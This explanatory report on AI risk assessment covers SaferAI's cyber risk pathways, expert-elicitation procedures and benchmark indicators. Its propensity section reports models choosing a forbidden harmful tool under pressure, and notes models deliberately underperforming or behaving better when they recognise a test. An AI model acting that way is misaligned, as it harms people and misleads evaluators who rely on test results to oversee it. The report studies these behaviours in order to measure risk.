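Four cybersecurity experts helped revise the list over several rounds, and nine scenarios remained. Six concern targets with money or valuable data: phishing by hobbyists, data theft, the sale of network access, denial of service, and ransomware against small and against large companies. Two concern disrupting small and large infrastructure facilities, and one concerns espionage by states. With the small and large versions, the team can ask whether AI helps the same attackers move on to bigger targets. No scenario covers the fourth kind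 of target, transport and emergency services.

Other teams could apply these principles to a different harm, although expected uplift is awkward to use because a panel has to guess whether AI raises the risk before it has modelled anything. In the finished models, the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, so the guess may have been wrong for the other two.

Murray and colleagues then had to divide each attack into steps. Security engineers often use *attack trees*, which set out the possible routes to an attacker's goal. The team decided against them because a tree for one network would not represent a whole class of targets, data at that level of detail are sparse, and experts could not estimate so many branches. Instead they used the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' objectives, such as gaining initial access. They left out any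 tactic whose failure would not clearly defeat the whole attack.

They divided some tactics further into techniques, the specific methods an attacker might use, and joined these with one of three gates. The same gates work for the welfare office. Suppose a resident can object to the city, which succeeds half the time, or complain to the ombudsman, which succeeds 40% of the time:

| Gate | Meaning | Chance of success |
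|---|---|---|
| AND | Both must succeed | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the resident can try both | 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the resident can try only one | 45%, if half the residents choose each |

The first two results assume that the outcomes are independent. If the ombudsman tends to agree with the city, the OR figure is too high.

In the cyber models, an attacker has to succeed at every included tactic, and each tactic either succeeds or fails. Murray and colleagues accept that this ignores partial success and tactics that help an attack but aren't essential. An attacker may also use a tactic several times and get better at it, but the experts give a single probability for all the uses together. These simplifications keep the number of questions manageable but make the models somewhat less realistic.

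### How fine should the steps be?

Granularity, meaning how finely a panel divides the pathway, affects almost everything that follows. In the welfare example, a panel could ask only how many of 100 wrongly refused residents get the decision reversed. Or it could ask how many realise the refusal is wrong, how many of those appeal, and how many of the appeals succeed.

The finer questions are easier to answer because different people know about different steps. A social worker may know roughly how many residents understand the refusal letter, and an ombudsman may know how appeals turn out. Narrow steps are also easier to match to narrow tests. A test of how well a chatbot explains official letters would inform the panel's estimate for the first step but add little to its estimates for the others. If most residents drop out at one step, the city also knows where help would matter most.

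But splitting the question into finer steps leaves out some routes to an outcome. A caseworker might discover the mistake while handling another request and correct it without any appeal. An ombudsman who answered the single question from experience would probably have counted such cases, but the three-step version excludes them.

Experts may also picture different mechanisms. Suppose two experts estimate what share of residents notice a mistake and what share of those get it corrected. One is thinking of old income records, which are easy to spot and fix, and answers 90% to both questions. The other is thinking of wrongly coded rules and answers 10% to both. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the organisers instead average the answers at each step and then multiply, they get 50% × 50%, or 25%, which matches neither mechanism nor an even mixture of the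 two. The SaferAI cyber team avoids this error by calculating a total for each expert before combining them, but that does not help if one expert pictures different mechanisms at different steps.

In the general method, Murray and colleagues give five rules for deciding when to stop splitting:

- Continue until an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover all the ways in which AI could make a difference.
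- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
- Leave out steps that are helpful but not necessary.
- Leave out steps that would fail for the same reasons as an earlier one.
- Do not split a step if choosing the parts would add more error than an overall estimate, which is typically the case when data exist on the outcome but not on how it came about.

The rules about unnecessary and repeated steps matter because probabilities multiply. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of only 35%. If a panel tries to be thorough and adds steps that do not belong in the pathway, each extra step makes the harm look less likely than it is.

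The rule against branching keeps the model simple, but it means the model can't show what happens after a safeguard works or fails, as an event tree can. An attacker who fails at one step may try something else, and a single line of steps cannot represent this unless the experts allow for it in their estimates.

For the cyber models, the team added rules about when to divide a tactic into techniques. They divide it if AI's help would differ between techniques, and they include only the essential ones. They keep a tactic whole if it nearly always succeeds or if nobody knows how the attackers would proceed, which is often the case when the attackers are states.

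These rules still leave a lot to judgment, especially the last of the five. A sensible check would be to ask some experts the single broad question and compare their answers with the product of the estimates for the finer steps. If the gap were large, the panel should look for a missing route or a step it had counted twice, although the gap alone would not show which version was wrong.

### Harms without a clear beginning

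A step-by-step pathway suits a harm that starts with a recognisable event, such as an attack or a wrong decision, but some harms have no such event. Chin's environmental pathway goes from demand for AI to energy-intensive data centres, then to carbon emissions and environmental damage. Chin points out that this process is continuous. A panel using SaferAI's approach would have to estimate how often someone starts the sequence, which makes little sense for a data centre that runs all year. The panel would do better to estimate emissions over time.

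Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour-market disruption. But they intend it for all four of the Code's specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The method would fit a fake recording released just before an election well enough, but it would be much harder to apply to a campaign that wears down trust in the news over ten years, which could also meet the Code's definition of harmful manipulation.

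A pathway can also miss the effect of feedback. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell sharply and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. One large sell order led to further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. A pathway from the order to the loss would be correct, but it would not explain why the fall grew so large. Chin cites the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control and recommends STPA for non-linear risks, but uses flowcharts for both risks rated as non-linear.

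In a *causal loop diagram*, arrows can return to an earlier point. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes reinforcing loops, in which a change leads to more of the same, from balancing loops, which counteract it. In the welfare office, residents who lose faith in appeals might stop making them. The city might take the drop in appeals as a sign that the tool works well and give caseworkers less time to check it, which would lead to more mistakes and even less faith in appeals. An ombudsman who investigates when complaints rise would add a balancing loop.

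Several works apply this thinking to AI. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how AI models used in property markets can influence the prices they are supposed to analyse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, includes a loop in which AI-driven advertising increases consumption for the sake of growth and profit, and argues that such loops are one reason single interventions often fail. These examples illustrate loops without measuring them, so they support looking for loops but not any particular estimate of harm.

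Panels can draw causal diagrams together. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that AI companies try causal mapping, particularly for competition between developers, because it shows how risks interact. It also warns that the exercise can be difficult to lead and that the basic method doesn't estimate likelihoods. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes that a wider range of stakeholders add to and criticise the diagrams, which researchers can then turn into simulations.

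To run a simulation, the panel needs to know how strong each loop is, because the diagram doesn't show whether an error will shrink or grow. Suppose a property model overvalues houses by 10%, and buyers and sellers partly follow its valuations. If half of the error carries into each new round of data, it falls to about 1% after three rounds. If each round instead makes the error a tenth larger, it reaches about 13% after three rounds and keeps rising.

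*A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (2016) describes an attempt to simulate a map of raw-material production that 13 people from industry, local authorities and non-governmental organisations had drawn together in a one-day workshop. Different mathematical functions gave inconsistent results for the same map, and the choice of function often affected the results more than changes to the map did. The researchers decided to analyse only the map's structure. A panel on labour-market disruption would be wise to do the same until it has data on the strength of the loops in its map.

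## How are the experts chosen and the discussion run?

A panel on the ransom attack needs a model evaluator, a police investigator and hospital staff, because each knows only part of the pathway. It also needs a risk analyst, who may know little about these fields but can notice when two steps depend on the same cause. Organisers from the AI field will probably find hospital staff the hardest to recruit, because they have few contacts in hospitals. Without hospital staff, the panel is likely to describe the break-in in detail but only guess at the resulting deaths.

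Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend 10 to 20 participants. They cite evidence that groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12 members, but this presumably holds for groups where everyone can answer the question. On a panel of 12 with four kinds of expertise, perhaps three people can judge a given step well. Organisers should therefore count the experts for each step as well as the total.

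Hemming and colleagues say that publications, experience and peer recommendations help organisers find candidates but are poor predictors of who will judge well. The best predictor is a person's record on closely related questions, which organisers rarely have. Hemming and colleagues suggest admitting anyone who can understand the questions, and making a real effort to vary the panel's ages, backgrounds and specialisms. Murray and colleagues are more selective for their quantified models and want people who know both AI and the field of harm. They also keep the same people for a whole model, because estimating one step helps them estimate the next. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work, and few people with both kinds of knowledge have that much time.

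Some qualified experts will work for AI companies. Employees of the company whose model is under assessment know the model best, but they also have the most to lose if the panel identifies an alarming pathway. Organisers could let them brief the panel and answer factual questions but leave the ratings to others. This loses some well-informed ratings, which seems acceptable when the result may decide whether the company can release the model. The organising team can also have conflicts of interest. Hemming and colleagues describe four roles: a coordinator, a facilitator who leads the discussion, an analyst, and a "problem owner" who needs the answer. One person may take several roles only if there is no conflict of interest. A company that wants to release a model is a problem owner, so it should not also supply the facilitator.

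If a panel discusses biological weapons, its notes could help an attacker. Hemming and colleagues recommend codenames, encrypted folders and a limit on how long organisers keep the data, but these measures mainly protect the experts. To protect everyone else, the panel could describe what the attacker must achieve at each step and leave out the method. An expert can usually explain that novices fail at a step because they lack laboratory skill, without naming the technique. A vetted specialist could also read each expert's written reasons before the others see them. If the details of a step matter, a small group with security clearance could judge that step separately, although fewer people could check its reasoning.

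### What the briefing has to fix

Before anyone gives an opinion, the experts need to have the same situation in mind. A briefing for the hospital case might specify:

- **Actor:** a criminal group of about ten people who have used ransomware before but cannot find new software flaws themselves
- **Access:** an ordinary paid account, with the provider's usual safeguards, through which the model can run code
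- **Defences:** a regional hospital that tests its backups once a year and has no security staff at night
- **Time horizon:** attacks in the 12 months after the model's release
- **Harm:** at least one death that would not have occurred if the computers had been working

The briefing should also define every trait and the phrase "contributes to". An expert who takes the phrase to mean "makes more likely" will accept far more links than one who takes it to mean "is necessary for".

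Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a large Delphi study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked experts how severe each risk would be if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against it. They kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. This may be tolerable for a broad ranking, but it is much worse for a pathway, because an expert who imagines strong hospital defences is judging a different attack from one who imagines weak defences.

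Organisers disagree about how much evidence to provide at the start. Hemming and colleagues hold back background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor on a number they have just read, even an irrelevant one. Murray and colleagues send as much context as possible with the questions, including incident reports and how often similar events have occurred. An expert who doesn't know how often ransom gangs succeed will give a poor estimate of how often they would succeed with AI. But if the panel is still deciding which steps exist, a vivid report of one attack may lead everyone to draw that attack. When the panel is drawing a map, it seems better to define the terms and the scenario at the start and provide the incident reports after the first round.

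Hemming and colleagues also ask at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, to check the draft questions for ambiguity. The organisers then hold an introductory meeting. Between that meeting and the discussion, panel members may consult anyone except each other. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the rounds take another two to six weeks for up to 30 questions.

### Four established procedures

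**Classical Delphi.** RAND, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agreed. The experts never meet. They answer questionnaires over several rounds, and between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names. The process ends when the answers meet a chosen standard of agreement or stop changing, or after a planned number of rounds.

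Because the experts do not meet, nobody can dominate the discussion in person, and because comments are anonymous, the others read a junior researcher's argument without knowing who wrote it. But the experts cannot question each other directly, and what they learn depends on the quality of the summary. Anonymity is also limited in a small field. If the panel has only one hospital manager, for example, everyone will know who wrote the comment about backup generators.

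**The IDEA protocol.** IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first research the questions and answer alone. For a quantity, the protocol has a four-part question. Suppose the organisers ask how many of 100 attempts by the group in the briefing would get into a hospital's network. One expert might answer:

1. Lowest plausible number: 2
2. Highest plausible number: 11
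3. Best guess: 5
4. Confidence that the true number lies between 2 and 11: 60%

The organisers ask for the extremes before the best guess, because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to stay close to it. They use words such as "plausible" and "realistic" to discourage useless limits such as 0 and 100. They also usually ask for a confidence level of at least 50%, because anyone less confident thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range.

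Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst converts their ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

*L*, *U* and *B* are the lowest, highest and best estimates, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level. When *S* is 80%, the expert's range of 2 to 11 becomes 1 to 13. This stretching is crude, and the analyst has to cut off impossible values such as negative numbers. It is meant to make the ranges comparable for the discussion, and experts can correct theirs in the next round. Hemming and colleagues still ask experts to choose their own confidence level, citing evidence that experts are less overconfident when they do. For the probability of a single event, they leave this question out, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

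The experts next see a graph of everyone's answers, labelled by codename. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach agreement. Each expert then privately estimates again, and the analyst averages these second-round estimates. Some other protocols instead give more weight to experts who did well on test questions. Hemming and colleagues admit that taking separate averages of the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits did poorly in recent comparisons with more complex methods. They keep it because it is quick and participants understand it.

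In one of their examples, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but a single high answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, only three people changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion helped, mostly by correcting one answer. The first-round median was no higher than 0.50, so an analyst who used it would have been nearly as close without any discussion.

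**SHELF.** The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, also begins with private judgments. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) covers several ways to collect them. In the quartile method, an expert divides the possible values into four ranges that seem equally likely. In the roulette method, the expert distributes chips among ranges to show how likely each one is. The experts then discuss their judgments and give a single set of probabilities for the whole group.

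The group tries to agree on what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert can accept the agreed judgment as a fair summary while still holding a different view. In *SHELF*, Gosling (2018) describes a facilitator guiding the group to a consensus. The result therefore depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to stop a confident speaker from taking over this last and most important step. According to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator can do this competently by following the documentation carefully. That may be true when the panel is estimating a routine quantity, but it seems optimistic when the panel includes both a regulator and the company it regulates.

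RAND and clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles developed the **RAND/UCLA appropriateness method** to combine medical research with expert opinion. After a literature review, panel members privately rate a long list of items from 1 to 9. They then meet to discuss the items on which their ratings differ, and everyone rates the items again. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, reproduces a form on which doctors rate two treatments for angina, with a separate line for each combination of how many vessels are diseased and how well the heart pumps.

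The panel does not have to agree, but the method defines disagreement. On a panel of 8 to 10 people, the members disagree if at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three fall between 7 and 9. The threshold is four at each end for 11 to 13 people, and five for 14 to 16. Without disagreement, a treatment counts as appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. Everything else counts as uncertain.

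| Procedure | Anonymity | Interaction | Is consensus the aim? | Group result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Delphi | Answers and reasons carry no names | Written summaries only | Often | Usually a median and the spread of answers |
| IDEA | Estimates carry codenames | Discussion between two private rounds | No | Average of the second estimates |
| SHELF | First judgments are private, the group judgment is open | Meeting with a facilitator | Yes, on the impartial observer's view | One set of probabilities |
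| RAND/UCLA | Ratings are private, the discussion is open | Meeting about disputed items | No | Median and a test for disagreement |

All four methods have experts answer privately first, which limits dominance at the start. IDEA and RAND/UCLA also limit it at the end, because an expert who kept quiet in the meeting can still give a dissenting answer afterwards. IDEA has the most specific defences of the four against anchoring (the question order and the delayed background papers) and overconfidence (the stated confidence level). It looks like the best default for estimating the numbers in a pathway, especially as it works by email as well as in person.

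### Deciding whether a link belongs

IDEA and SHELF were designed for estimating uncertain quantities, while a panel drawing a pathway first has to decide what the steps are. If two experts estimate 10 and 20 successful attacks, 15 may be a sensible compromise, but the panel can't average their views when one includes a link and the other leaves it out. RAND/UCLA is closer to what the panel needs, because its members judge separate items and can end in recorded disagreement. However, its organisers write the list of items, and deciding what to list is a large part of drawing a pathway.

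The following procedure is a construction from these methods, not an established protocol, and its thresholds are proposals:

1. **List privately.** Each expert writes down the traits and steps that could lead to the harm in the briefing, including traits that matter only in combination. The organisers do not show a list of their own yet, so as not to anchor anyone.
2. **Pool the lists.** The organisers merge duplicates, remove names and write each link as a full claim: "In this scenario, trait X makes step Y more likely, because Z." They keep the odd suggestions. Then they compare the pool with a published list, such as the 37 sources of risk in the EU's Code of Practice, and add any plausible source that everyone has missed. The experts check that the merging has not changed their meaning.
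3. **Rate privately, with reasons.** Each expert rates every link from 1 (does not belong) to 9 (clearly belongs), gives a reason and says what evidence would change the rating. "I cannot judge this" is a permitted answer. A separate question asks whether the harm could still happen without the step.
4. **Discuss the split links.** The panel uses the RAND/UCLA definition of disagreement and spends its meeting on the links that meet it. The facilitator first asks each side to describe the sequence of events it has in mind.
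5. **Rate again, privately.** If the discussion has shown that one claim was really two, the panel rates both.
6. **Stop as planned.** Before the first round, the organisers announce that there will be two ratings and no more. The panel includes a link with a median of at least 7 and no disagreement, and leaves out one with a median of 3 or less and no disagreement. All other links stay on the map, marked as contested.

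The layout of the form can affect the ratings. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings*, a study of a RAND/UCLA panel on rectal cancer, looked for pairs of scenarios whose ratings made no clinical sense together. For treatment before surgery, these inconsistencies fell from 5.62% to 2.25% after discussion. In the second round, there were none where the two scenarios appeared on the same page. A panel on AI should put similar links side by side, such as the same trait with and without internet access.

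Suppose 12 experts rate two links in the hospital case. The first is that a model's ability to plan over long periods helps the group break in. The second is that the model's skill at persuasion makes deaths more likely, because the group can draw out the ransom negotiations while the computers are down. With 12 experts, a link counts as split if at least four ratings fall at each end of the scale.

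| Link | Ratings in order | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, first rating | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 6.5 | Split, so discuss |
| Planning, if the criminals direct every step | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | Leave out |
| Planning, if the model works unattended | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | Include |
| Persuasion, second rating | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 5.5 | Contested |

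In this invented case, the experts split over planning because the briefing mentioned that the model could run code but left out whether the criminals would supervise it. Once the panel considered supervised and unsupervised use separately, the experts largely agreed about each. They still disagreed about persuasion after hearing each other's reasons, perhaps because nobody knows how such negotiations affect patients. A third round might bring the ratings closer together, but it would put more pressure on the experts to compromise without giving them new evidence.

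The disagreement rule has a weakness that matters more for pathways than for medicine. If nine people rate a link 8 and three rate it 2, three low ratings are too few to count as a split, so the panel includes the link without discussion. Yet those three may be the only members who have worked in a hospital. The organisers should also compare ratings by type of expertise and send a link to discussion if the people who know that step best reject it. Letting members decline to rate a link also helps, because a link with only nine ratings counts as split if there are three at each end.

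Panels don't have time to rate every possible link this way. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that pace, the 148 possible pairs of the Code's sources and its four specified risks would take seven to ten days. A simple rating is quicker than a four-part estimate, but the panel would still need a separate scenario for each risk. It makes more sense to take one scenario at a time and rate only the links that someone has proposed.

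### A Delphi with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method on a far larger scale and for a different purpose: to find out which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable and who should act. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, each needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Only 4% of those who named an employer type worked at a frontier AI company, and about 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America.

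The experts took part in three online rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. The rounds covered 24 risk domains from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the domains they claimed to know, so the number of experts per domain ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For severity, each expert distributed 100 points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers, anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of the comments.

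These five risks had the highest average severity if current practices continue:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
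| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10% and all 24 were still at 5% or more. The experts considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable and assigned most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose models.

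"Catastrophe" here includes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a comparable collapse of democracy or privacy, so the 21.5% covers all of these outcomes and not only mass deaths. The order of the five risks means little, since their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and all five intervals overlap. The intervals describe uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, which could be wrong even if it is measured precisely. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk may be worse calibrated than practised forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

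In later rounds, the organisers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, which probably encouraged experts to keep them. The main text and the supplement give different rules for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility. Both require 90% of ratings to lie within one point of the median, but the main text also requires more than 60% to fall on the median itself, while the supplement requires more than 50%.

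The study does not contain risk pathways, and its categories would be awkward steps in one because they are different kinds of things. Dangerous capabilities are traits of a model, competitive dynamics are a condition in the industry, and a cyberattack is something a person does with a model. All three could appear in a single pathway in which companies race to release a model that can find software flaws, and criminals use it against a hospital. Saeri and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities overlap with weapons and cyberattacks, and that two experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. They did not ask the experts which measurable traits would lead to that harm, so a developer with a new test result could not use the ranking to work out whether the risk had changed.

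The experts' comments come closer to linking capabilities to harms. One expert expected that by 2030 models could complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks on their own, and that this would enable sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This is a short risk pathway that starts from something evaluators can test. Saeri and colleagues shared the comment with other experts in a summary, but nobody rated the link itself. After its members have made their own lists privately, a panel could collect such comments and have members vote on each proposed link and give their reasons.

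## How is a step tied to a test of a model and given a number?

A panel can draw a pathway without a particular model in mind, but to judge how much a new model raises the risk, it needs evidence about that model at every step where AI could make a difference. An *indicator* is a measurable result that serves as this evidence. For the step in the hospital case where the group breaks into the network, the organisers might choose the model's score on a test of finding software flaws. Experts would then estimate how likely the break-in is at different scores.

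### Choosing an indicator

Murray and colleagues compare four kinds of evidence. Red-teaming (specialists trying to get a model to do something harmful) and uplift studies (people attempting a task with and without AI) are the most comprehensive, but they are expensive, and their results apply to one model that a newer one soon replaces. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce. The team therefore uses benchmarks, which evaluators can run cheaply on every new model, and selects them by these criteria:

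- **Unsaturated:** the best models still score well below the maximum, so the benchmark can separate stronger models from weaker ones.
- **Accepted by researchers:** other researchers cite the benchmark often, or influential leaderboards include it.
- **Relevant:** the tasks resemble what the attacker has to do at that step, and specialists in the field confirm this.
- **Statically scored:** no AI system grades the answers, because a change of grader would make old and new scores incomparable.
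- **Rankable by difficulty:** the organisers can put the tasks in order and assume that a model which solves a hard one also solves the easier ones.

The team also prefers a few substantial, realistic tasks to a large set of multiple-choice questions. The last two criteria on the list are mainly for convenience, and Murray and colleagues say later work could relax them.

For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues reviewed 24 benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Its measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them, and the AI being tested has to detect, exploit or patch each one. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four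 ways, combined the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check some of them.

### What a score leaves out

The *inference gap* is the difference between what a test measures and what its result means in the real world. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers plant a flaw in the system, but a hospital's software may have no flaw that the model can reach. Even if it finds one, criminals using the model may not know how to exploit the flaw, or a technician might notice them and disconnect the server. A relevant benchmark narrows the gap, but the experts still have to judge these possibilities.

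Neither benchmark in the cyber models tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers access. The team used both for social engineering steps anyway, assuming that an AI model's other abilities improve along with its score. The largest uplift from the AI systems of the time was for phishing by hobbyists, and that estimate depends on some of the least relevant indicators in the cyber models.

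A score can also be too low because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability or because the model deliberately did badly. In the general method, Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty would be larger than every other if they included it in their calculations, since it would lower the estimates in all the risk models at once.

A benchmark can apparently get into a top conference, and be cited afterwards, without anyone showing that it measures what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the *construct validity* of language-model benchmarks, meaning how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare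 results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.52).

Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, whose writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A language model may do well on that exam but fail on the same kind of problem with larger numbers, and the weakness would not show in its score. Before accepting a benchmark as an indicator, panel members should therefore read some of its tasks and ask what makes them easier than the real step.

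### Propensities depend on the circumstances

Cybench and BountyBench test what a model can do. If the pathway begins with a model attacking a hospital unasked, the panel needs to know how often the model would do so when it had the chance:

harmful acts = (number of opportunities) × (share of opportunities the model takes)

Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a year, and a harmful shortcut is available in 1,000 of them. If the model takes the shortcut 2% of the time, the panel should expect 20 harmful acts a year. But if 100 of those 1,000 tasks have a tight deadline, and the model takes the shortcut in 40% of those and 2% of the other 900, the total rises to 58. An average rate from a test is correct only if the test has the same mix of circumstances as real use.

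*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured rates of this kind. The researchers gave models a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warned them against the harmful one. The safe tool returned errors whenever a model used it. The researchers then added pressure, such as a time limit or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on their measure of how often a model chooses the harmful tool. The score for o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same.

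Developers have since replaced both models, so the scores are of little use to a panel today. But if renaming a tool can nearly quadruple the rate, no single number can describe a model's propensity. The 79% also comes from a setting where the safe route was blocked, so a panel that applied it to ordinary tasks would greatly overstate the risk.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. If a model would otherwise act harmfully 10% of the time, but recognises four tests out of five and does no harm in those, evaluators will measure a rate of 2%. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the error. Evaluators could compare the result with records of real use, but only for acts mild and common enough to have happened already.

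Some researchers are adapting the statistics of psychological testing to this problem. In the usual models, more ability always means a better chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task, and they give each task an *ideal band*:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

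Here θ is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and *A* scales the highest point to 1. In one of their examples, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, and a model that is too cautious or too reckless can miss it.

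Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed twelve models to show different levels of four propensities, including risk aversion, and in most cases the measured levels followed the instructions closely. A model's instructions therefore partly determine its propensities, so the panel's briefing should include those instructions. The team also tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. Adding them improved the predictor's accuracy on benchmarks it had not seen before by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but did not significantly improve it on familiar benchmarks. Pathways to loss of control mostly involve agents that work on long tasks. The team expects propensities to matter more for these agents but has not tested this.

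*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test questions for 28 propensities, most of them from human psychology, such as need for power, narcissism and conscientiousness. One language model wrote each question to fit a band on a seven-level scale, and another estimated the band's lower and upper limits without seeing the intended ones. The second model matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. This checks the questions but does not measure the propensities of any AI system. The 28 propensities do not include lawlessness or collusion with other AI systems, which are both in the EU's Code.

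For now, a panel would do better to test the model in a copy of the situation described in the panel's pathway, with the same tools, instructions and pressures. It should then treat the measured rate as one piece of evidence and give a wide range.

### The baseline and the question for the experts

After choosing scenarios and dividing them into steps, SaferAI's researchers estimate a baseline from historical frequencies and case studies, and a specialist reviews it. In the cyber models, the baseline describes attackers who have no AI or whose AI could not solve even the easiest benchmark task. Much of the data is two or three years old, which helps because few attackers used AI then. But attackers seldom report their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks, so nobody has good figures for how often a given step succeeds.

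To test whether the review catches mistakes, the team replaced three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reasons for them, with false ones and sent the model to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer took part, and the experiment could not show whether the other nine probabilities were right.

Some scenarios have no useful baseline. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, there is no existing number of attacks to multiply, so the experts have to guess the number of attacks with AI directly. Murray and colleagues also note that a baseline without AI does not fit loss-of-control scenarios.

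After choosing the indicators, the team picks about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty for each step. For each task, the experts then estimate the step's value if that task is the hardest one the model can solve. "Can solve" means that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten on that task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones. The organisers encourage the experts to consider both the skill that the task requires and what else such a model could probably do. They skip steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since AI could raise those success rates by at most 18% in relative terms.

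In an invented example, criminal groups make 100 attempts a year on regional hospitals. They get into the network half the time. In a quarter of those cases they take over the main servers, and in 40% of the cases that remain they encrypt the records before anyone stops them. Each success causes $1 million in damage. The baseline is:

100 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 × $1 million = $5 million a year

Suppose that AI helps only with the middle step, taking over the servers. The panel's answers might look like this:

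| Hardest task the model can solve | Chance of taking over the servers | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.25 | $5 million |
| Task 1 | 0.26 | $5.2 million |
| Task 2 | 0.30 | $6 million |
| Task 3 | 0.40 | $8 million |
| Task 4 | 0.55 | $11 million |
| Task 5 | 0.70 | $14 million |

A model that can solve task 3 but not task 4 raises the expected damage to $8 million, an uplift of $3 million. When the next model comes out, its developer can run the benchmark and find the expected damage without consulting the experts again.

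### From single numbers to ranges

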